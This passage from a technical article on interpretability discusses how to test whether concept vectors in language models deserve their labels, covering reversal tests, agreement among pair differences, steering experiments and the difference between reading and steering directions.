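|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 93.3% | 50.0% | 6.0% |
| Logistic regression | 93.2% | 56.6% | 19.2% |
| Shared direction from CARE | 99.4% | 90.9% | 84.5% |
| Perfect detector of relative clauses | 95% | 50% | 5% |

The difference in means did almost exactly as well as a relative-clause detector would have, so its label should have been "relative clause", even though it would have scored 93% on an ordinary held-out test.

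CARE, the method proposed in the paper, fits a direction shared by all settings, plus an extra perpendicular direction for each one. The shared direction also did better than the other methods on some data not used in training. For harmful requests in Gemma 2B, its accuracy on a new dataset was 79.7%, compared with 66.5% for the best other method. But under a reversal, its accuracy on harmful requests fell to 44.5% in one layer of Qwen2.5 7B, which is worse than guessing.

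An analyst using this kind of test has to think of the relevant settings in advance. The test won't detect a confounder that is the same in every setting. For example, if every text about a plural subject also mentioned children, reversing the sentence structure would not reveal the confounder.

### Agreement among the examples

When the examples come in pairs, a difference in means is the average of the differences within each pair, so an analyst can check whether these differences point in similar directions. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* measures this by the average cosine between each pair's difference and the final vector.

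The thesis used 36 sets of two-choice questions about the behaviour and personality of an AI assistant. For each question, it compared a model's activations for the answer that fitted the behaviour with those for the answer that didn't. It then added the resulting vector to the activations and recorded how often the model's preference moved in the wrong direction. Steering was more reliable for behaviours with higher agreement, and when the activations for the two kinds of answer were better separated along the vector.

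This measure isn't the same as self-similarity. If every difference is the same true vector plus independent noise, and the average cosine with that vector is $c$, two vectors made from separate samples of $n$ pairs have an expected cosine of about

$$r = \frac{1}{1 + (1/c^2 - 1)/n}$$

With $c = 0.2$ and 250 pairs, this is 0.91. So a vector can be stable even if it poorly describes almost every example.

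The distribution of the cosines is more informative than their average. Suppose half the differences point along (1, 0) and half along (0, 1). The final vector lies between them and has a cosine of 0.71 with each. Independent noise in many dimensions could give the same average cosine with the final vector, but the cosines between individual differences would then cluster around 0.5. If those cosines are instead split between 0 and 1, the differences form two separate groups, and the analyst should probably split the concept.

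High agreement between the differences does not guarantee that the label is right. If the fitting answer was always "yes" and the other always "no", the differences might agree closely because they encode the word "yes" rather than the labelled concept. The measure also depends on how the examples are paired, even though the final vector does not, so it is unsuitable for sets with no natural pairing, such as striped objects and unrelated random photographs.

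The thesis also found that vectors made with different prompts for the same behaviour pointed in clearly different directions but worked about equally well. The same was true of the two kinds of vector that Nguyen and colleagues made for admitting a hint.

### Steering

All these tests, apart from the TCAV scores, use the vector to read activations. Steering adds the vector while the model generates text, to see whether the text changes as the label predicts. The usual formula is

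$$a' = a + \alpha\, \bar n\, \frac{v}{\|v\|}$$

where $\bar n$ is the typical length of an activation in that layer and $\alpha$ sets the strength.

Scherbakov and colleagues tested 1,035 of their pairs with 24 neutral prompts each, using three strengths from 0.1 to 0.5 at every layer in the middle third of each model. A language model scored each answer from 0 to 2 on how well it expressed the concept, how relevant it was, and how fluent it was. The final score was the harmonic mean of the three, which is 0 if any of them is 0. At the best layer and strength, the average was 1.24 for Qwen3, 1.27 for Llama 3.1 and 1.18 for Gemma 2.

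They report that steering works for almost every pair. The averages alone don't show this, since an answer with full marks for relevance and fluency gets 1.5 even if it expresses the concept only weakly. An average of about 1.2 could come from moderate success everywhere or from a mix of successes and failures. Scores for unsteered answers to the same prompts would help isolate the effect of steering, because some of those answers probably lean towards one side already.

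One of their examples also shows that successful steering may not confirm the exact label. When prompted for a post about whether people can change their socioeconomic circumstances, Llama wrote about determination and hard work if steered with the vector for hardiness as opposed to helplessness. With the reversed vector, it wrote that people born into poverty rarely escape it. "Optimism" would fit this change about as well as "hardiness". A natural control would be to steer with the valence direction, which accounts for a large part of these vectors. Only an effect beyond that of valence would support the more specific label.

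Martorell and Bianchi used a simpler comparison. A judge saw two responses steered in opposite directions and had to choose the one that showed more of the concept, such as the happier one. It was right in 63% to 97% of cases, depending on the model and concept. This is good evidence that the vectors are related to their concepts, but a vector that made responses both happier and more interested would also pass.

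### When steering barely works

Gangloff had much less success with his vectors for mathematical concepts. In one experiment, he took texts about a concept and added the vector of a broader concept, such as "rectangle" for a text about squares. He then turned steering off and scored the new text on the broader concept's vector. In R1-Qwen-32B, the scores moved in the expected direction only for steering strengths between 0.15 and 0.55. At higher strengths, the text became incoherent.

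Even within this range, readers would hardly notice a difference. When the vector was added at a strength of 0.36, the smaller R1-Qwen-7B used the broader concept's name 0.69 times per 100 words, up from 0.51. With unrelated prompts, such as "How many seconds are in a week?", it almost never used the name.

Gangloff checked whether the judge was sensitive enough by inserting one sentence about the broader concept into unsteered texts. The judge detected this change, which raised the score on the concept's vector by 0.15 standard deviations, but it didn't detect a change from steering, which raised the score by 0.21 standard deviations. Anyone who measured success only by the vector's score would have concluded that steering worked better than the inserted sentence.

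To explain the weak effect, he compared each concept vector with a writing vector, the direction that most strongly increases the model's tendency to write the concept's name. For mathematical concepts, the median cosine between the two vectors was 0.02 in the smaller model and 0.01 in the larger one. For emotions, the averages were 0.06 and 0.09, which are also small but several times the chance level of about 0.015.

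The difference matters because a step along the concept vector moves the activation along the writing vector by only the size of the step times the cosine. With a cosine of 0.02, the step would have to be 50 times as large as a step along the writing vector to promote the name equally, and the text would become incoherent long before that. With a cosine of 0.09, it would have to be only 11 times as large.

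A further experiment supports this explanation. Gangloff ranked all the tokens in the vocabulary by how much steering with a concept vector raised their probability. The concept's name had a median rank between 20 and 60 for emotions, compared with between 1,500 and 29,000 for mathematical concepts whose names aren't common words. Among 48 mathematical concepts, those with higher cosines had better ranks, with a rank correlation of −0.75 in the smaller model and −0.85 in the larger one. In the smaller model, the ten with the highest cosines had a median rank of 13, about as good as the emotions.

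But a text can be entirely about a concept, such as groups, without containing its name. Most of the mathematical names also consist of several tokens, and Gangloff used only the first token for those. When he compared only concepts with single-token names, emotions were still much better aligned with their own writing vectors than mathematical concepts were, but this left just 15 mathematical concepts.

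He suggests that emotions are easier to write because they affect the tone of nearly every word. In a mathematical text, the next word is often a connecting word such as "therefore", whatever concept the text is about. If he is right, steering should work better at points where the text could name a mathematical object. He has not tested this, and he did not steer whole texts with emotion vectors under the same conditions.

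### The best direction for reading and the best for steering

Mathematics may be an extreme case, but reading and steering can favour different directions for ordinary concepts too. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, studied truthfulness and sentiment in three language models. They did not compare just a classifier and a difference in means, but a whole range of directions between them:

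$$w_\lambda \propto (\Sigma_W + \lambda I)^{-1}(\mu^{+} - \mu^{-})$$

Here $\Sigma_W$ is the covariance of the activations within the positive and negative sets. When $\lambda$ is small, the direction fully adjusts for this covariance, as a good classifier would. As $\lambda$ grows, it approaches the difference in means.

Stronger steering usually has more effect on everything, so the directions were compared at strengths that changed the model's predictions on neutral sentences equally. The best directions for reading were close to the classifier end, with an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the difference in means. Steering worked best closer to the difference in means. This was true for both concepts in all three models, and for 59 of 60 combinations of concept, model and depth when ten depths were tested.

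For truthfulness, the best reading direction changed the model's preference for true answers only 21 to 64% as much as the difference in means did. For sentiment, the two steered about equally well, and a direction between them was 27 to 56% more effective. But that advantage shrank or disappeared when the researchers used matching texts for reading and steering.

The difference between filters and patterns explains most of this. In the earlier example from Haufe and colleagues, the filter and the pattern had a cosine of 0.45. If only movement along the pattern affects the output, a step along the filter has 45% of the effect of an equally long step along the pattern. Sadeghi and Becker found that a prediction based on this idea correctly located the best steering directions in all six combinations of model and concept.

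A vector can also fail in the opposite way, steering the model well but classifying examples poorly. In *Do You CARE to Generalize?*, the difference-in-means vector for harmful requests in Gemma 2B classified only 44% of examples correctly when the association between harmfulness and prompt style was reversed. Yet moving activations along it still made the model much more likely to switch between refusing and complying. The vector probably contained both harmfulness and prompt style, and prompt style could cause classification errors without having much effect on whether the model refused.

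### What a failed steering test means

A vector can fail a test because of the layer, the strength, the prompts or the judge, so an analyst should check that the test could have succeeded before concluding that the label is wrong. Gangloff's experiments include two good controls for this. The writing vectors put the concept's name at a median rank of 1, so adding a vector at that layer could change the output. The judge also noticed a single inserted sentence, so it could detect a modest change in content.

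If the controls work but steering fails, this vector is not a practical way to make the model express the concept under those conditions. The vector may still detect the concept, because detection and steering depend on different properties of a direction. A classifier's weights may be the wrong kind of vector for steering, so the test is worth repeating with the difference in means.

How much the failure counts against a label therefore depends on what the label is supposed to mean. If "abelian group" means that the vector makes a model write about abelian groups, weak steering is direct evidence against the label. If it means that the vector detects texts about abelian groups, weak steering is almost irrelevant. If it means that the vector distinguishes abelian groups from other groups, the earlier result that $S_3$ scored higher than the integers is better evidence against the label.
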